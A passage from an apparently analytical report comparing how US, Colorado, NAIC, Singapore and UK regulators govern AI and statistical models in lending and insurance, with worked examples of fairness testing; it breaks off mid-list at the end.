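Nobody has published a count of how many lenders have stopped testing their models for disparate impact since July. Lenders' incentives are mixed. The CFPB expects them to save money on testing, documenting business needs and evaluating alternatives. It accepts that some consumers may be refused credit or pay more as a result, but thinks housing and state law will limit both effects. One commenter predicted that banks would barely change their compliance programmes, since states and private plaintiffs can still bring claims. Greenberg Traurig warns multistate lenders not to stop monitoring. Applicants can also sue up to five years after a violation, by which time a different administration may run the bureau.

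However, lenders may now see testing itself as risky. Several commenters who supported the rule asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' race to check their own results. The bureau declined, saying the answer would be too detailed for a regulation. A cautious lawyer could treat that refusal, together with the bureau's constitutional concern about racial balancing, as a reason to advise against testing. BLDS and SolasAI, the two compliance companies in the first lawsuit, sell this kind of analysis and probably would not have sued if they had expected demand to hold up.

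Outsiders will also find it harder to detect any change in small-business lending. On 1 May 2026 the CFPB cut back a separate set of reporting requirements. Lenders will no longer have to report the prices of these loans or their reasons for refusing them, according to the CFPB's summary of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*.

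## Colorado's insurance law and the insurance commissioners' model bulletin

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover insurance, which American states largely regulate themselves. Two state approaches to insurers' AI therefore survived the federal changes of 2026. Colorado's legislature banned unfair results and told the state's insurance commissioner to write rules for testing. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are public officials, published a model bulletin asking insurers to govern their own AI. Nearly half the states have adopted the bulletin.

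### Fairness when prices follow risk

Insurers charge people according to their risk. State laws have long banned "unfair discrimination" in insurance, but this traditionally meant charging different prices to people with the same expected costs. A price that matched the risk was considered fair, regardless of who paid more.

Suppose customers with low credit scores cost a car insurer $1,200 a year in claims, customers with high scores cost $800, and the insurer charges exactly those amounts. If 30% of racial group A and 60% of racial group B have low scores, the average premium is $920 in group A and $1,040 in group B. Group B pays 13% more on average, even though each price matches the cost of claims and the insurer never looked at race.

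A ban on credit scores would remove that gap, but it would shift some of the cost of a risk that partly reflects past inequality onto other customers. If the groups were the same size, the insurer would have to charge everyone $980. Customers with high scores, including those in group B, would then pay $180 more than they cost to insure. Many of them would leave if a rival found another way to identify them.

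### What Colorado's law covers

Colorado's legislature took a middle position in 2021. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169*, an insurer's use of outside data, or of a model that uses such data, is unfair discrimination if three things are true:

- The data or model correlates with a protected trait, such as race, sex, religion or disability.
- Its use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait.
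- The outcome exceeds the "reasonable correlation" to the insurance practice, including losses and costs.

The insurer's intentions don't matter, as with disparate impact in lending. ThinkAdvisor's *What Colorado's New Data Regulations Could Mean for Insurers, Agents* (2023) points out that this departs from the historical meaning of unfair discrimination. But the third condition still allows pricing by risk. In the car insurance example, the $120 gap matches the difference in claims, so it is probably lawful. If the insurer charged customers with low scores $1,500 although they still cost it $1,200, the gap would grow to $210, and $90 of it would have no basis in claims. The statute doesn't specify how large an excess is unlawful.

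Outside data includes credit scores, social media and shopping habits, location, home ownership, education and court records. The rules for models apply only to those that use such data, so a life insurer's model that uses only the applicant's answers and medical history is exempt, however sophisticated it is. Most commercial insurance is also exempt, although the law covers some small-business policies with premiums of $10,000 a year or less.

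### What insurers have to do

The Colorado Division of Insurance's governance rules took effect for life insurers in November 2023. The division extended them to private car insurance and health plans in October 2025, but not to home insurance. Its *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires much of what SR 11-7 set out for banks, including an inventory of models, continuous monitoring and oversight by the board. It classifies telematics, the driving data that a car sends to its insurer, as outside data. Insurers must give customers enough information to take "meaningful action" after an adverse decision. If a health insurer uses a covered model to help decide whether to refuse a treatment, a medical provider must be ultimately responsible for the refusal.

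Unlike SR 11-7, the regulation has penalties, up to the loss of the insurer's licence. An officer must sign an annual report attesting to compliance, or the insurer must submit a plan to fix the problems. An insurer that uses no outside data must file a signed statement each year saying so. As under the Dutch framework, insurers judge for themselves whether the rules apply, but Colorado's regulator can investigate and punish an insurer that files a false statement.

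The regulation is narrower than the statute because its framework for finding unfair discrimination covers only race. The Division also dropped some of its own proposals. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), a law firm's guide, lists two that would have mattered to customers. One would have made insurers evaluate their outside data for bias and document the evaluation, and the other would have made them explain clearly how a model contributed to an adverse decision.

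### Estimating race from a name and address

Colorado's law doesn't require insurers to ask customers their race, so the test the Division proposed for life insurers in September 2023 relied on statistical estimates of race, as the tests of Upstart's model had. The method, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), starts with the racial makeup of people who share the applicant's surname. It then adjusts for how common the applicant's first name and home area are in each racial group.

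Suppose there are only two groups, and that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, and Black people are three times as likely as white people to live in the applicant's area. The odds that the applicant is Black are then 40/60 × 2 × 3, or four to one, a probability of 80%.

This calculation assumes that names and addresses are unrelated within each racial group, which is only roughly true. In a letter to Colorado's commissioner, the American Academy of Actuaries (2023) warned that the conclusion could also change depending on whether the insurer uses the 2010 or 2020 census, and whether it assigns each applicant to one group or uses the applicant's probability of belonging to each group.

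### The proposed test for life insurers

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* set out these steps for approvals:

1. The insurer estimates every applicant's race.
2. It compares Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with white applicants. It may adjust for age, gender, tobacco use, policy type and amount of cover.
3. If a gap is statistically significant and at least five percentage points, the insurer has to look for the variables responsible.
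4. It fits a model of its decisions twice, once without race and once with it. If the weight on any outside variable changes, that variable counts as unfairly discriminatory and the insurer must fix the problem.

A similar test applied to premiums, with a trigger of a 5% difference in the price per $1,000 of cover. According to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023), insurers would have reported their results every year from April 2024.

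Suppose a life insurer approves 9,000 of 10,000 white applicants and 840 of 1,000 Black applicants, and the permitted adjustments make no difference. The gap is six points and about five standard errors, so the insurer should have to test further. But it sees only estimated race. Suppose 20% of the applicants it labels Black are really white, and 3% of those it labels white are really Black. If the mislabelled applicants are typical of their true groups, the insurer gets the result in the last column:

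| | True groups | Estimated groups |
|---|---|---|
| White approval rate | 90.0% | 89.8% |
| Black approval rate | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Gap | 6.0 points | 4.6 points |
| Further testing? | Yes | No |

The labelling errors mix the two groups and shrink the measured gap to below the trigger. If the insurer instead used accurate probabilities in its calculation, it would get about six points again and would have to continue. Whether this insurer passed would therefore depend on which lawful method it chose. Labelling errors can also make the gap look too big. If the model penalises a mostly Black area, for example, the white residents it refuses may be labelled Black.

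A smaller insurer could pass the test because it has too few applicants for the gap to be statistically significant. With 1,000 white and 100 Black applicants and the same approval rates as above, the true gap would be only about 1.6 standard errors. The American Academy of Actuaries raised this problem for small companies and also asked why insurers couldn't adjust for health history, an ordinary reason to refuse life insurance.

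The fourth step, by contrast, was too easy to fail. As the Academy explains in its letter, adding a variable to this kind of model often changes the weights on the others. The draft allowed no margin, so an insurer would have had to treat credit scores as discriminatory even if their weight moved only from 0.50 to 0.49. The test also used no data on deaths or claims, so it was a poor guide to whether a gap exceeded the difference in risk, which is the standard in the statute.

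### Why the test isn't in force

In 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, gave the Division its own draft regulation, which let insurers choose how to infer race. In a letter that July, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) supported the flexibility but questioned whether Colorado had enough life insurance applications to produce statistically significant results. In a second letter, after a public meeting on the proposal in September, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) agreed with speakers who thought premiums were a poor thing to test because they depend on many factors outside the models.

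That flexibility has a good technical justification because methods of inferring race keep improving. But it lets an insurer pick the method that shows the smallest gap, a temptation German banks also faced with their default estimates. The Division could reduce this risk by requiring insurers to report the results of every method they tried.

The Division has adopted neither version. According to the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*, life insurers asked what to write about testing in their annual reports when no testing rules existed. The Division excused them from describing any tests. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the Division reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026, and that the waiver now covers life, car and health insurers until testing rules exist.

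This also leaves the governance regulation incomplete. It requires insurers to remedy unfair discrimination that they detect through the Division's testing requirements, but the Division has none. The statute's general ban still applies, but insurers have no official method for checking whether they comply.

The five-year wait for a test supports the industry's argument that binding rules are slow. However, the Division put the first governance duties into force in less than two and a half years. It stalled on the numerical test, where each choice of threshold or method determines which insurers fail.

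### The model bulletin and New York's letter

The NAIC adopted its model bulletin in December 2023. It isn't law, and it takes effect in a state only when that state's commissioner issues a version of it. Mills (2026) reports in *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* that 23 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted it by early 2026.

The bulletin reminds insurers that existing insurance law applies to decisions that AI makes or supports. It says each insurer should have a written programme for this use of AI, with controls proportionate to the possible harm to customers. The programme should say who has authority over the systems, how the insurer develops and checks them, and how it oversees suppliers. An examiner can ask to see all of this. The bulletin encourages tests for unfair discrimination but sets no method or threshold, so an insurer can follow it without measuring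 whether outcomes differ by race.

New York's financial regulator took a third approach in July 2024 with Circular Letter No. 7. It tells insurers not to use AI or outside data in underwriting or pricing unless they can show that the result isn't unfairly discriminatory. An insurer that finds a disproportionate effect on a protected group should look for a legitimate explanation and then for a less discriminatory alternative, much as in the disparate-impact test for lenders. The letter suggests several statistical measures but leaves the choice to the insurer.

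| | Colorado | Model bulletin | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Statute and regulation | Guidance | Guidance |
| Scope | Outside data, and models that use it, in life, private car and health insurance | AI in insurance decisions generally | AI and outside data in underwriting and pricing |
| Tests for unfair gaps | Official method still missing | Encouraged | Expected, with measures the insurer chooses |

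New York also requires the fullest explanations. According to Debevoise, insurers there must give customers details of all the information behind an adverse decision, including its source, which would help someone correct an error in a credit file. Colorado's "meaningful action" wording is looser, but a short explanation of what to change may be more useful to a customer than a long list of data.

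### The commissioners' evaluation tool

An insurer can write a good programme and ignore it, so the NAIC has been developing a questionnaire for examiners. It began as the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and is now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Twelve states, including California, Colorado, Connecticut and Florida, started a pilot in March 2026. The papers of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) contain the fifth draft, which has four parts:

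- Part A counts the insurer's AI systems in each area, from marketing to claims, and asks which affect customers directly.
- Part B covers the written programme, including tests of systems from suppliers.
- Part C covers high-risk models.
- Part D covers the data that models use.

Examiners may stop after the first part if the insurer uses little AI. The draft also covers generalised linear models, the statistical formulas that insurers have used in pricing for decades. This is sensible because an old formula can contain a proxy for race as easily as a new one. The narrative version of part B includes questions about how often and by what methods an insurer tests its systems, but not about what gaps between groups it found.

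The commissioners planned to revise the draft twice more and consider it for adoption at their autumn meeting. Even the final version would be optional for states. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, describes it as one more option for examiners, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*. But a state that uses it can require insurers to answer, and Foley warned its clients in *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* that participation in the pilot could be mandatory for insurers in some states.

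Examiners will need to look beyond what insurers tell them. In August Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the commissioners that when he asks about governance, insurers most consistently answer that a human is in the loop. He hears this mostly in conversation and has seen little documentation. He suggested that an insurer should be able to give an example of a person who challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. The Fed and the OCC once proposed much the same check on whether validators had influence.

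He also pointed out that many insurers may depend on the same supplier, while each sees only its own dependence. Colorado makes the insurer responsible for models it buys and lets the supplier send documents straight to the Division. The NAIC's questionnaire likewise reaches suppliers through the insurer. Since 2024, a separate NAIC group has been working on how commissioners could oversee data and model suppliers directly.

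Some states may go beyond a questionnaire. Connecticut, one of the pilot states, has proposed continuous testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and would require mechanisms to halt unauthorised actions by AI, according to *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026).

### Insurers' objections and consumer groups' replies

Insurers' broadest objection is that the law already covers AI. When the NAIC asked in 2025 for views on a possible model law, some insurers and trade groups replied that existing rules on unfair trade practices were enough, according to Mondaq's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*. Many respondents wanted the commissioners to find out how insurers use AI before writing more rules, and several recommended the evaluation tool for this. But trade groups then heavily criticised the tool, Hilton reported in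 *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*.

Their argument about existing law is convincing if unfair discrimination means unequal prices for equal risks, because the old rules ban such pricing whatever technology the insurer uses. The argument is much weaker as an answer to concerns about proxies that accurately predict risk, which the traditional definition permits. The two sides therefore disagree more about what insurers owe to groups with higher average risks than about AI.

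Consumer groups say the old definition hid a problem. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) argued that credit scores tend to raise premiums for people of colour, and that Colorado's law would make insurers look for unfairness they had long accepted. In a statement the federation published, Chuck Bell of Consumer Reports objected to car insurers' use of credit scores and job titles, saying that these penalise people for their economic status instead of assessing how safely they drive.

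Insurers can answer that a credit score may predict claims even though it doesn't measure driving. Bell's objection would still stand, because a careful driver with a poor score can't lower the premium by driving more carefully. Telematics might satisfy both sides better, since it measures driving. But it can record where and when someone drives, which may reveal race or income, so Colorado has good reason to include it.

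Debevoise objects that estimating race with BIFSG brings a significant error rate into any test. That is a reason not to punish an insurer for one result near the threshold, but a weaker reason not to test, because an insurer that never estimates race won't find even a gap of 20 points. ThinkAdvisor reported in 2023 that the District of Columbia had collected data from car insurers itself to look for unintentional bias. An authority that does the calculations can apply one method to every insurer, so insurers can't pick the method that favours them.

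### Results that the public can't see

Colorado has no official test results to publish, and insurers' annual reports are confidential. The statute treats everything insurers file under it as a trade secret. Journalists can't get the filings through open-records requests, and customers can't use them as evidence in private lawsuits. The commissioner may use them in enforcement and publish combined or anonymous figures. The Division had to report to legislators on any changes in insurance rates the law caused, but that duty expired in July 2025, before a testing rule existed.

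In the NAIC pilot, states also keep insurers' answers confidential under their own laws. The NAIC's August papers describe how examiners used the questionnaire but not what they learned about customers. No public data show whether any insurer in Colorado or the pilot states changed a price, paid a claim or withdrew a model because of these rules.

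## Singapore's move from shared principles to supervisory guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the country's central bank and also supervises banks, insurers and securities firms for both solvency and conduct. It has addressed AI without issuing a binding rule. In 2018 it published principles written with firms, then spent several years helping firms turn them into tests and handbooks. On 7 October 2026 it issued supervisory guidelines for the whole industry.

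### What the 2018 principles left open

The 14 principles cover fairness (four), ethics (two), accountability (five) and transparency (three). Some would help someone who is refused a loan. Customers who ask should get a clear explanation of what data the firm used and how it affected the decision. They should also be able to request a review, in which the firm considers any relevant new information that it can verify.

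The main fairness principle is looser. Firms shouldn't systematically disadvantage people through AI "unless these decisions can be justified". A bank that refuses young applicants more often than others could cite their default rate, the profit it would lose by treating them like everyone else, or the cost of rebuilding its model. MAS didn't say which of these would be an acceptable justification, how large a gap between groups needs one, or which groups to compare.

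Under one of the two ethics principles, firms should align their use of AI with "the firm's ethical standards, values and codes of conduct". A firm with low standards could easily comply. The other principle helps a little, since it holds AI to at least the standards that apply to human decisions.

Singapore has no law like the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which lists the groups protected in lending. Banks therefore had to decide for themselves whom the fairness principles protected. Singapore's parliament listed protected characteristics in 2025, but only for employment.

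### How Veritas turned fairness into a test

In 2019 MAS announced Veritas, a consortium of banks, insurers and technology firms that would work out how to check an AI system against the principles. Its first papers, in January 2021, covered credit scoring and customer marketing. The method for fairness has five parts. Suppose a bank applies it to a personal loan model that uses age as an input:

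1. The bank writes down what the model is for, whom it could harm and how to measure that harm. It decides that the worst harm is to refuse someone who would have repaid, so it will compare approval rates among good borrowers under 30 and good borrowers aged 30 or over.
2. It examines the data and the model for unintended bias. For example, the records may contain too few young borrowers.
3. It measures the disadvantage by running the model on past loans.
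4. It checks whether it can justify using personal attributes. Here it removes age, retrains the model and compares the results.
5. It plans how to monitor the model in use, including what size of gap would trigger a review.

Parts three and four might produce these figures:

| Past borrowers the model would approve | With age | Without age |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30, repaid (1,000 people) | 700 (70%) | 760 (76%) |
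| 30 or over, repaid (4,000 people) | 3,400 (85%) | 3,320 (83%) |
| Defaulted (500 people) | 150 (30%) | 165 (33%) |

Removing age shrinks the gap from 15 points to 7. The model would approve 60 more good young borrowers, but 80 fewer good older ones and 15 more people who defaulted. If a good loan earns $500 and a default costs $5,000, the change costs the bank $85,000.

The bank now knows what a smaller gap would cost, which it couldn't have learned from the principles alone. But the method doesn't determine whether $85,000 is too much. Upstart and Relman Colfax reached an impasse over the same kind of question, but Relman Colfax, as an outsider, at least had the right to argue. A bank that follows the Veritas method can decide this alone. It also chooses how to measure the gap, and its data on past loans exclude everyone it refused.

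Veritas later released free software for these calculations, so cost is now a weak excuse for not testing. Uncertainty about what to test has lasted longer. In January 2026 the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA, 2026), a trade body with about 150 members, was still asking MAS what "protected attributes" meant in Singapore, how to handle proxies, and how far fairness testing should go. ASIFMA represents many international firms that may never have used Veritas, and asking for clarity is a common way to slow a regulator down. Still, these are basic questions to be asking more than seven years after the principles appeared.

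### The 2024 review of banks

In 2024 MAS reviewed how selected banks managed the risks of their AI models, including generative AI, and it published its findings in a paper that December. The paper mostly describes good practices. These include independent validation or peer review before launch, depending on the AI's risk, and monitoring afterwards, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management*, a law firm's summary. MAS also described banks that kept inventories of their AI and rated each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the bank relied on it.

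Banks were weaker in the newer areas. They were at an early stage with generative AI and mostly extended their existing controls to cover it. They also struggled to get enough information from suppliers, and some ran extra tests to make up for what suppliers wouldn't disclose.

Much of what MAS did next followed from the review. Rahmat Lim reports that MAS was already considering guidance for all financial institutions, based on the same areas. The draft guidelines of November 2025 included the three-part risk rating and the extra tests of suppliers' AI. Fintech News Singapore's *MAS AI risk management guidelines* confirms that MAS drew on the review and on discussions with firms.

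The review is a weaker explanation of why MAS wanted firmer expectations for everyone. It covered major banks, which probably have the best controls in the industry, so it couldn't show how badly a small insurer or fund manager was doing. Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth* attributes the change to the technology itself, which had become faster, more autonomous and more deeply embedded in firms' operations than the AI MAS had in mind in 2018. That seems more likely. Like SR 11-7, the review was about managing models, so it provides little evidence of whether customers got fairer decisions.

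### A handbook written alongside the draft

While MAS consulted on its draft guidelines, a second consortium, MindForge, was writing instructions for following them. MindForge began in 2023 with generative AI and later widened its work to all AI. On 20 March 2026 MAS published the consortium's detailed handbook, with case studies from member firms. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore’s MAS Rolls Out AI Risk Toolkit*, 24 banks, insurers, capital markets firms and other companies helped to develop it. It followed a shorter handbook for executives, which Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* also describes as a companion to the proposed guidelines.

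The detailed handbook has the same four-part structure as the draft guidelines, which Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* outlines. MAS later used the same division to set starting dates:

| Part of the guidelines | Matching part of the handbook | MAS expects firms to comply from |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of AI | Scope and oversight | 7 October 2027 |
| Systems, policies and procedures for managing AI risk | AI risk management | 7 October 2027 |
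| Controls over the AI life cycle | AI lifecycle management | 7 October 2028 |
| Capability and capacity | Organisational enablers such as skills and infrastructure | 7 October 2028 |

Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management Published for Singapore* notes that MAS was still reviewing comments on the draft when the handbook came out. MAS was deciding what firms should achieve, and firms were explaining how to achieve it before MAS had finished. This uses firms' knowledge well, but an examiner may come to treat the handbook as the normal way to comply. A small insurer would then have to meet a standard that much larger competitors wrote. ASIFMA's members wanted some detailed guidance, and asked MAS for checklists and for simpler templates for small firms, but they were divided over guidance on inventories because it might turn into a prescription.

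### What firms resisted

The consultation ran from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, Linklaters described the draft as generally less prescriptive than the EU AI Act but expected compliance to require major work from firms. ASIFMA supported the overall approach but objected to many of the parts that would have cost its members the most.

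MAS had proposed that a firm with material exposure to AI risk set up a dedicated committee drawn from different departments. ASIFMA replied that most firms already have risk committees that can do the job, and wanted regional or global committees to count too. Using existing committees is reasonable, since a new one would not guarantee better oversight. Relying on regional or global committees is riskier, because a committee in London may know the model better but has less reason to notice that it treats Singaporean customers badly.

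It also objected to the full inventory, which would have recorded every use of AI. ASIFMA warned of an "immense operational burden" and suggested recording all the details only for higher-risk uses. That would save a lot of work on tools that summarise meetings. But a firm would have to judge each system's risk before deciding how much to record, and the Dutch insurers' first audit showed how differently firms judge the risk of similar applications.

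ASIFMA's most persuasive argument was about complexity, which the draft treated as one of three measures of risk, alongside impact and reliance. Most ASIFMA members thought complexity was a poor guide to risk, because a simple model can seriously harm customers while a complex internal tool may not harm them at all. The OCC makes much the same point in its framework for American examiners. But complexity makes errors harder to find, and ASIFMA accepted that it could be a secondary factor.

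The dispute over suppliers was probably the most important for customers. Most of the firms wanted the guidelines to cover AI that they buy, but not AI that a supplier uses while providing some other service. They argued that a bank can't control a system that runs entirely on the supplier's side. But under that scope, a bank could keep a loan-screening model out of the guidelines by paying a supplier to run the model and deliver the decisions, instead of buying the software.

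ASIFMA wanted flexibility on committees, inventories and documentation, but more detail on fairness, on what to tell customers about AI, and on what a proper channel for redress would look like. Firms seem happy to decide how to organise themselves but much less happy to decide what counts as fair. If so, the 2018 principles left them free to define fairness when that was the freedom they least wanted.

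### The guidelines of October 2026

The final guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, which the American banking agencies left out of their guidance in April. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations: firms should establish clear accountability for oversight, manage AI risks throughout the life cycle, manage the risks from third parties' AI, and match their effort to the risk. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* that boards and senior managers should set the firm's appetite for AI risk and its policies.

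ASIFMA got some of what it wanted:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Consider a longer or phased start in place of 12 months for everything | Granted: two parts start after one year and two after two years |
| Keep the guidelines principles-based and proportionate | Granted, as in the draft |
| Leave out AI that suppliers use in their own services | Apparently refused |
| More guidance on systems with several AI agents | Postponed: MAS plans to consult firms in 2027 on guidance for agents |

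CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that financial institutions are accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. The word "operate" matters most because it covers a company that screens applications for a bank. Being accountable for a system doesn't give a bank access to it, so banks will need to negotiate better contracts or run their own tests.

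The phased start has a drawback for customers. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the controls over the AI life cycle apply only from October 2028. In the draft, those controls included fairness, explanations and most of the detail on suppliers. If MAS kept that arrangement, firms will have a year to set up oversight and risk systems before it expects them to meet the standards that most affect borrowers. This order is practical because a bank has to find its models before it can test them, but large banks were already keeping inventories in 2024 and could have started sooner.

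### What happens to a firm that falls short

MAS's guidelines are not legally binding, unlike its notices, and it chose not to issue a notice here. A firm that departs from guidelines commits no offence and faces no civil penalty for the departure itself. But how well it follows them can affect MAS's overall assessment of its risk, and a firm with a worse assessment can expect closer supervision. The guidelines therefore carry more weight than the current American guidance on models, because the American agencies have promised not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

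MAS can take severe measures against a firm that it decides manages technology badly, which gives boards a strong reason to meet its expectations. After repeated failures of digital services at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, MAS required the bank to hold extra capital, which reached about S$1.6 billion in 2023. MAS then barred it from making non-essential IT changes for six months.

Customers report an outage at once, however, whereas MAS would have to look for wrongful refusals. Singapore also has no law on discrimination in lending, so a gap in refusals between groups would give MAS less to act on than it would give an American regulator. MAS would probably have to fault the bank's risk management, so a bank with an unfair model but good records might be safer from regulatory action than one with a fair model but poor records.

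### Whether the principles failed

The principles worked fairly well as a way to develop methods. Veritas produced a usable fairness test just over two years after they appeared, while Colorado still has no official test for insurers. Singapore was faster partly because Veritas let each firm choose the fairness measure and the acceptable gap. The principles also gave firms practice in working with MAS, and in July 2026 they started working together again to develop safeguards for AI agents (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*).

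The principles did badly as a standard that customers could rely on. MAS has published no figures on how many customers asked for an explanation or a review, how many reviews changed a decision, or whether any bank's approval gap shrank. The principles may have improved all of these, but a refused borrower in Singapore has had to rely on the bank's own account.

MAS's move to guidelines is only weak evidence that firms misbehaved. In Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, the state becomes stricter when an industry abuses its freedom. MAS published no evidence of abuse, and it kept the principles when it added the guidelines. It seems to have acted because AI had spread to more firms and more decisions than a voluntary approach could cover.

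The stronger criticism is that MAS waited too long. By early 2021 it had a fairness test for credit models and a group of firms that had worked on it. MAS could have told the largest banks then that it expected them to use the test, and dealt with smaller firms and newer kinds of AI later.

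## The United Kingdom's choice to rely on general rules

Singapore wrote AI guidelines that carry no penalty of their own. The United Kingdom relies mainly on binding general rules, which require a result or assign a responsibility without mentioning technology.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the frameworks that UK regulators say already cover AI. Of these, the Consumer Duty, the Senior Managers Regime and a statement on model risk called SS1/23 matter most to a borrower.

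### What the three frameworks require

The Consumer Duty is a set of FCA rules that took effect in July 2023. A firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes acting in good faith and avoiding foreseeable harm. It must also monitor outcomes, check whether some groups do worse than others, and deal with the problems it finds. The law firm Linklaters says in *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* that the Duty could lead firms to make sure their AI doesn't discriminate against vulnerable or legally protected customers. But the Duty doesn't oblige a lender to lend to everyone, and the FCA hasn't said how large a gap in outcomes between groups is too large.

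The Senior Managers Regime makes named people answer for parts of a firm. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can punish the manager responsible for that area, but only if it shows that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. With AI, it may be hard to tell which manager was responsible. Addleshaw Goddard points out that many people may be involved. One manager may have bought a loan model, for example, while a second checked it and a third uses it.

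SS1/23 comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and took effect in May 2024. It does roughly the job that SR 11-7 did in the United States, and it is also guidance. It has five principles:

- Identify models and rank them by risk.
- Govern them, with a senior manager accountable for the whole framework.
- Develop and use them soundly.
- Validate them independently.
- Limit the damage when a model performs badly.

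Unlike the American guidance, SS1/23 asks banks to check that their data contain no inappropriate bias. But it covers only banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements.

### A model that wrongly refuses loans

Suppose one of those banks buys a model for personal loans and launches it in January. The bank used to approve 55% of applicants who had moved to the UK in the past three years. The new model approves 40%, because it treats a short British address history as a sign of risk. In April a monitoring report shows the drop, but nobody acts until December. By then 2,000 recent arrivals have applied, and the bank finds that 300 of those it refused met its own lending standard.

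Under the Consumer Duty, the bank itself is responsible for the harm. If it tested the model properly before launch, it could argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable between January and April. After April that defence is very weak. The FCA wouldn't have to explain how the model reached each score or prove that anyone meant to discriminate. It could fine the bank, stop it from using the model, or make it compensate the 300.

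Under the Senior Managers Regime, the FCA would look at what the head of lending did, including whether they asked for results by group before launch and read the April report. Saying that the supplier had vouched for the model probably wouldn't be enough. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system, because he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its main supplier properly. That case didn't involve AI, but a manager who accepts a supplier's word about a loan model is in much the same position.

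Under SS1/23, the PRA would ask whether anyone independent had validated the model and why nobody acted on the April report. But it is unlikely to take the lead. If each loan was for £5,000, the wrongful refusals would involve £1.5 million of lending, which is too little to threaten a large bank.

| | Who answers | For what | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Duty | The bank | Foreseeable harm to the 300 applicants | FCA |
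| Senior Managers Regime | The manager responsible for the area | Failing to take reasonable steps | FCA or PRA |
| SS1/23 | The bank, through the manager accountable for model risk | Weak validation and monitoring | PRA, as part of supervision |

A fourth law, the Equality Act 2010, may be the most direct. It bans indirect discrimination, which is close to disparate impact, unless the firm can show its practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Act's definition of race includes nationality and national origins. A bank would struggle to justify refusing people who met its own standard. All UK lending is therefore still subject to the kind of test that American regulators removed from their credit rules in July 2026. Bird & Bird's *The FCA publishes its expectations of UK financial services firms* notes that the FCA reminded firms of the Act in 2024, and that biased risk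 assessments could shut some customers out of the market.

### How the refused customers get redress

A refused applicant starts by complaining to the bank, which normally has eight weeks to reply. An applicant who is still unhappy can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, and the decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. In 2024, the FCA pointed to this route for harm from AI, according to Mondaq's *The FCA's AI Update Integrating the UK Government's 5 Principles*. Customers can also go to court under the Equality Act or data protection law, but they can't sue a firm for breaching the Consumer Duty.

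Suppose each of the 300 then borrowed £5,000 for three years from another lender, at 24% interest instead of the bank's 9%. Each would pay about £1,300 more, and together they would pay about £400,000 more. If only 15 of them complained and won, the bank would pay about £20,000.

Most applicants probably wouldn't complain, because they would have no reason to suspect a fault. Data protection law helps a little. Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, explains that firms must give people meaningful information about the logic and likely consequences of automated decisions. Applicants refused without human involvement can also ask for a person to review the decision. But neither right would let one applicant find out about the other 299. Only the bank or a regulator can see the pattern, so full redress depends on the bank admitting the fault or the FCA investigating.

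### The FCA's reasons and the Treasury Committee's criticism

The FCA's main reason for adding no AI rules is that the technology changes quickly. Braidwood (2026), in a guide from a company that sells AI compliance tools, reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, ruled them out in December 2025 because AI changes "every three to six months". According to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*, the FCA repeated its position in June 2026. In July, its chair, Ashley Alder, said that relying on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime had been critical to keeping pace.

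But speed doesn't explain why the FCA hasn't said how large an approval gap a lender should investigate, since the threshold wouldn't depend on the kind of model the lender uses.

On 20 January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised this approach in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). They said that by waiting to see what happened, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. They worried about opaque credit and insurance decisions, the exclusion of disadvantaged customers, and unregulated financial advice from chatbots. They had also heard that opaque models fit badly with a regime that expects senior managers to show they understood and controlled the risks.

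The committee wanted three things:

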